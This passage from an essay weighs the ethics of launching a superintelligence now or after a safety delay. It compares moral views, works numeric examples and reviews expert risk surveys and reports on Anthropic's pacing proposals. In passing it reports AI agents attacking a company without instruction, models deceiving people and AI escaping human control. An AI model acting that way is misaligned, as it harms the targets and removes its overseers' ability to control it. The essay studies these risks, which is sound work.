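Jones then makes the planner care more about the distant future. If AI doesn't reduce the death rate, the planner becomes more cautious. In the middle row, the acceptable risk for infinite income falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. This is mainly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. With his numbers, the planner gives the later population about eleven times as much weight after a success as without AI, so a one-in-eleven chance of success, or a 91% risk, is enough to break even. In a simpler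 example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling the length of life doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%.

The planner here counts future people fully and still takes an enormous gamble. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones compares AI now with no AI ever, while Bostrom's 2003 argument compares settling the stars now with settling them a little later. If the alternative were a permanent ban, and only advanced AI could get people to the stars, the total view would justify almost any risk short of certain extinction, because success would mean over a trillion times as many people as now live on Earth.

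Jones says it may be best to delay AI until the risk has fallen as far as it can. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's model to allow pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the original code. In the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases.

### Neutral about new people

The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we should make people happy but can be neutral about creating more happy people. If he is right, the trillion people who would never exist because of Parfit's second war don't count against it, and that war is only slightly worse than the first. Knutsson goes further, holding that adding beings never makes things better in itself and that the best possible population is zero.

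A defender of the total view can agree that a couple who decide against having children wrong nobody. She can say that they still have a weak reason to create a happy person, that their own plans easily outweigh this reason, and that a trillion such reasons may add up to a strong one. Someone who follows Scanlon will reject adding the reasons together.

Broome has raised a more awkward problem for neutrality. Suppose the world would be exactly as good as before if we added a woman who lives for 40 years, and also if we added the same woman but she lived for 80. Then her living 40 years would be exactly as good as her living 80, which is absurd. Someone who is neutral about new people could answer that adding her makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either. That avoids the absurd conclusion, but it makes it hard to say how much risk of extinction is acceptable.

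Neutrality also doesn't help people who defend AI by pointing to the happy lives it will create, since neutrality gives those lives no weight either.

### Small chances of enormous futures

Thomas, in *The Multiverse and the Veil*, considers lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion. With 10 billion people around each star in the supercluster, that would be worth 100 trillion lives per generation, over 12,000 times the number of people now alive. A government that acted on this reasoning could impoverish its citizens, or let most of them die, for a tiny improvement in humanity's chances of survival. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, conclude that democratic governments should not base policy on the argument because it would justify such extreme sacrifices.

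Some argue that governments don't need to count future generations, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more to prevent catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this analysis to AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing.

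This answers the objection for safety spending, but it doesn't settle when to launch. Enormous numbers can also dominate calculations of what benefits the living. In the passage of *Astronomical Waste* that favours speed, a 1% chance of living for billions of years might justify almost any haste. Limiting how much good one outcome can contain would weaken both arguments, but it would also weaken the case that extinction is far worse than killing 99% of people.

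### Gambling with the living

The total view gives no special weight to people who already exist. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay, accuses utilitarians at AI companies of holding beliefs that could lead them to risk human extinction. If AI systems can feel, and can turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people can, the total view would favour giving them nearly everything. The essay warns that utilitarians who had to choose between keeping humans in charge and creating a vast population of blissful AIs would gamble with human survival.

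*Astronomical Waste* gives this charge some support. Bostrom estimates that the supercluster could support about a million billion times as many simulated people as biological ones, so nearly all the value he describes would come from simulated lives. He also defines an existential risk as a threat to intelligent life that began on Earth, so if flourishing AI systems replaced humanity, this would not clearly count as an existential catastrophe.

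The essay is much weaker as evidence about what AI developers would do. It relies mostly on developers' links to the effective altruism movement and on a Berkeley researcher's guess that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with AI replacing humanity because it would be morally superior. It also concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

Someone who counts the whole future can reply that doing so usually makes her more careful with the lives of people alive now. She wants a launch risk below 1% in a case where Bostrom's patients would accept 19%. But many living people would die while she waited. She would also accept a very large risk if she became convinced that rejecting AI now meant rejecting it forever, and people who fear losing their chance are easily convinced of that.

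She could avoid these results by adding moral limits, such as a ban on imposing large risks on people without their agreement. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that such mixed views might or might not lead to the same conclusions, depending on what they add. This limit would protect people now alive from being put at great risk for the sake of a larger future, but it would also mean that their consent matters after all.

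## One set of odds put to each view, and the evidence on the odds

Suppose developers can launch a superintelligence now or wait ten years. If they launch now, there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 5% chance of a lasting bad outcome that some people survive, and an 85% chance of success. If they wait, safety research halves both risks, and the chance of success rises to 92.5%. These odds are illustrative and are the same for every view. A success gives each person 1,400 more years of life, as Bostrom assumes, and a lasting bad outcome counts as zero years.

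Launching now gives anyone alive 0.85 × 1,400 = 1,190 expected years. Someone who survives the decade of waiting can then expect 0.925 × 1,400 = 1,295 more years. Bostrom's average adult has 40 years left and a constant 2.5% risk of dying each year, so she has a 78% chance of surviving the wait. Waiting therefore gives her about 1,020 expected years, including those before the launch, so she should prefer to launch now. A five-year-old with a 99% chance of surviving the decade would get about 1,290 expected years by waiting, so she should prefer to wait.

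Waiting lowers the risk from AI by 7.5 percentage points for both, but the adult has a 22% chance of dying before the launch and the child only a 1% chance. The adult should prefer to launch now even if ten more years of research would make AI perfectly safe, because waiting would then give her only about 1,100 expected years of life.

### Old and young

A 40-year-old in a rich country has about a 97% chance of living to 50. Bostrom's average adult has a 78% chance of surviving the decade, which is more like that of a 70-year-old. The table shows how much this difference matters.

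| Person | Chance of surviving ten years | Expected years if developers launch now | Expected years if they wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with three years to live | None | 1,190 | 3 |
| Bostrom's average adult | 78% | 1,190 | 1,020 |
| Average living person, at the actual death rate | 92% | 1,190 | 1,200 |
| 40-year-old in a rich country | 97% | 1,190 | 1,270 |
| Five-year-old | 99% | 1,190 | 1,290 |

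The two options are equally good for someone with a 91% chance of surviving the decade, which in rich countries means a person of about 60. So the comparison with surgery favours launching for people who are old or seriously ill, and waiting for children and most younger adults. For the average person now alive, the options are almost equally good.

People in poor countries have, on average, somewhat more reason to want an early launch, but only if they would share in the benefits. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap narrows if we count the years people have left, because poor countries have younger populations, but it doesn't close.

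Bostrom doesn't think that having had less life gives the young a stronger claim when they and the old want different things. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to the drug. But both patients would die at the same age without it, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill a girl at five and her grandfather at 80. Someone could therefore agree with Bostrom about the drug and still think that the girl's loss should count for more.

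### Someone born in twenty years

Whoever is born twenty years from now can't die during the wait. The chance that AI has succeeded by then is 85% if developers launch now and 92.5% if they wait. If we count only the futures in which anyone is born, which excludes extinction, the figures are 94.4% and 97.4%. Waiting is better on either count. These odds apply to whoever is born then, not to any particular person.

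All these results depend on the numbers assumed. If ten years of research made AI no safer, Bostrom's adult would lose about 940 years of expected life by waiting, and the child and the unborn would be almost unaffected, so none of them would have a reason to wait.

Launching now would also be better for both the child and the unborn if a pandemic or war had more than about an 8% chance of destroying humanity during the decade of waiting and a successful AI would have prevented it.

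The child should also want an early launch if she is impatient and success would improve her life as well as lengthen it. If she discounts the future by 3% a year, and a year after success is twice as good as a year now, launching early is worth the equivalent of about 55 years to her, and waiting is worth about 53.

The adult should wait instead of launching if success would bring much less than 1,400 years. With only 60 years after a success, she could expect 51 years from launching and 52 from waiting. She should also wait if safety research progressed faster than the example assumes. If the lasting bad outcome were treated as worse than death, the child would have a stronger reason to wait, but the adult would still prefer to launch unless that outcome were very much worse.

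### What each view implies

The table gives the verdict of each view on the original numbers.

| View | Verdict | Premise that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante interest of the old and sick | Launch now | They may not live through the decade |
| Ex ante interest of children and most younger adults | Wait | They will almost certainly live through it |
| Consent of the living (Häggström) | Neither, until a solid majority agrees | Developers must ask people who can answer |
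| Presumed consent (McCormick) | Neither | We may presume consent only to very slight risks taken for others' benefit |
| Approval after the fact | Either | Only survivors can answer, and most of them would be living after a success |
| Shiffrin's view of harm | Neither, unless AI would prevent serious harm | Making good lives better rarely justifies harming people without their consent |
| Jonas's rule | Neither | Nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity |
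| Non-identity argument | Whatever is best for the living | People have no complaint about a choice they owe their existence to |
| Roberts's comparison of chances | Wait | Each possible person is equally likely to be born either way if humanity survives |
| Contractualism, ex ante | Launch now | We compare complaints one at a time, and a dying patient has the strongest |
| Total view | Wait, for much longer than ten years | Every future life counts, and extinction would prevent nearly all of them |

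On these numbers, the strongest complaint again belongs to the patient with three years to live. She would lose 1,187 expected years of life if developers waited. If they launched immediately, the five-year-old would lose about 100 and someone born in twenty years about 41. The contractualist verdict would reverse only if endangering the child counted about twelve times as much as failing to rescue the patient.

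The patient's claim assumes that cures arrive almost immediately after a launch. If they took ten years, she would die either way. Someone with 12 years left would then have the strongest complaint, because they would live to see the cures after an early launch but not after a late one.

We can't decide by choosing whatever is better for somebody and worse for nobody, since each option is worse for someone. The total view favors waiting longer than ten years. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI kept falling at the same rate, someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would wait about 34 years, until the risk from AI was down to 1.4%.

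Some of the views that reject both options would reject them at almost any plausible odds. Jonas would object to a 1% risk of extinction, and Häggström would want a vote even if there were no risk. The evidence on the odds matters most to people who rely on ex ante interest or the total view.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

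The survey asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. A year earlier, 1,321 researchers had answered the same question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the later survey, about half the researchers gave a figure below 10% and about a quarter gave 25% or more.

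The 15% total risk in the example lies between the survey's median and mean, but the survey supports it less directly than this suggests. The question combines extinction with outcomes that people survive, so the answers don't show how the risk divides between them. It also doesn't specify that developers launch a superintelligence now, so someone who expects them to spend 20 years on safety first could answer 10% and still think an immediate launch far more dangerous.

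Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues. Respondents answered in December 2024, more than 18 months before AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

The respondents' predictions about progress also depended heavily on the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answers implied an even chance by 2042. It also asked when every occupation could be automated, and those answers implied an even chance by 2098. Since similar questions produced dates 56 years apart, the respondents' estimates of the chance of catastrophe may be just as sensitive to wording.

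The choice of respondents matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who go to a talk about AI risk are probably more worried than average, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

Individual experts disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but warns that some of the estimates are for extinction and others for permanent disempowerment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents a survey in which many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Experts might worry more if they knew more, or, equally, people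 who are already worried might be the ones who study the subject.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). That month Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Also that month, the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

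The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in the first nine days of October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Almost four in ten wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), apparently about the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. The sample is small, and a researcher who finds a risk plausible may still think it unlikely.

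Surveys can't measure the risk itself, but researchers could improve the questions. They could ask separately about extinction and about lasting bad outcomes with survivors, and ask what the risk would be if a superintelligence were launched in a given year. Researchers could also predict events that will happen soon, such as how often new AI systems will attack targets that nobody told them to attack. Those who predict such events well would deserve only somewhat more trust on the larger question, since predicting accidents in tests is a different skill from predicting the end of humanity.

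### Other dangers and the size of the gain

The child and the unborn do better by waiting unless other dangers have more than about an 8% chance of destroying humanity within the decade. Published estimates are well below that. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, including one in ten from AI. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each. The dangers on his list other than AI add up to about 9% over the century, or a little under 1% per decade.

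In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on such questions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent prediction record, put it at 1%. Both groups considered AI the largest single danger. Even if other dangers were three times as likely as Ord estimates, waiting would still be better for future people.

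The coming decade might be much more dangerous than an average one, though. Bostrom worries that AI systems just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons, build swarms of armed drones or start a major war. A pause would also prolong the world's exposure to the systems that already exist. If governments needed a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, it could make a lasting tyranny more likely.

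Past experience can't settle how large these dangers are, because humanity has never gone extinct and there is no record of engineered pandemics to study. Experiments could answer narrower questions, such as how much an AI system helps an untrained person make a pathogen, and how far improved vaccines and disease monitoring would limit the damage. If ordinary precautions removed most of the danger, the case for using a superintelligence to remove it would be weak.

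The size of the gain is at least as uncertain. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. But people cured of those diseases would still grow old, and Bostrom's 1,400 years depend on stopping ageing. Trials of treatments for ageing would be the best evidence on whether that is possible, but a trial showing that people live decades longer would take decades.

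### What a delay would buy

Halving a risk over ten years means reducing it by about 7% a year. Bostrom's examples include assumed rates of 1% and 10%, but nobody has measured the real rate.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he believes that an extra year or two to make models safe before they reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He doesn't give a figure, but if two years halved the risks in the example, even Bostrom's average adult should wait, since she could then expect about 1,230 years of life instead of 1,190. Waiting two years would benefit her if it cut the total risk from 15% to below about 11%.

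Amodei thinks a delay would have achieved little in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are dangerous enough to learn from. His main example is a swarm of agents run by OpenAI that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Bostrom likewise expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves. The argument is plausible, but Amodei heads a company that would go on improving its models during the slowdown.

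In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that a year or two of slowdown would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and probably an agreement with China. If he is right that the risk will fall slowly, Bostrom's average adult has less reason to wait, while the child and the unborn may have reason to wait much longer than ten years. But if the risk today is 50%, the adult should also want to wait nine or ten years, even with the risk falling at only 7% a year.

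Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes Amodei's essay of 30 November as saying that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Amodei called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later models. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

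The AI Futures Project has modelled how much time these measures would buy. Its figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates more roughly that if six more generations of models separate us from the point at which nobody can stop AI, six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether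 or not its rivals do the same.

These estimates concern time, but the comparison depends on how much risk that time removes. Even a small reduction can justify a short delay. A five-month wait would be worthwhile for Bostrom's average adult if it cut the total risk from 15% to about 14%. Provided that researchers use the time well, hardly anyone except the dying has a strong interest in refusing a delay of that length.

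A ten-year wait would need rival companies and governments to agree. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed with Amodei's first essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also supported it. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Lifland would pause now to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without letting China win.

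Better tests would help show whether a delay was working, but tests can be surprisingly uninformative. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. Ten passes in a row would favour the lower figure by only about three to one. Bostrom recommends deciding when to launch as test results come in, instead of fixing a date. This works only if developers are willing to stop when the results are bad.

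Independent evaluators could also compare the same model before and after a pause. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems during its six-week delay. There was plenty to fix, but that count does not measure how much the risk fell. For METR to check that, Anthropic would have to publish its estimate of the risk before the pause and how far it expected the work to lower it.
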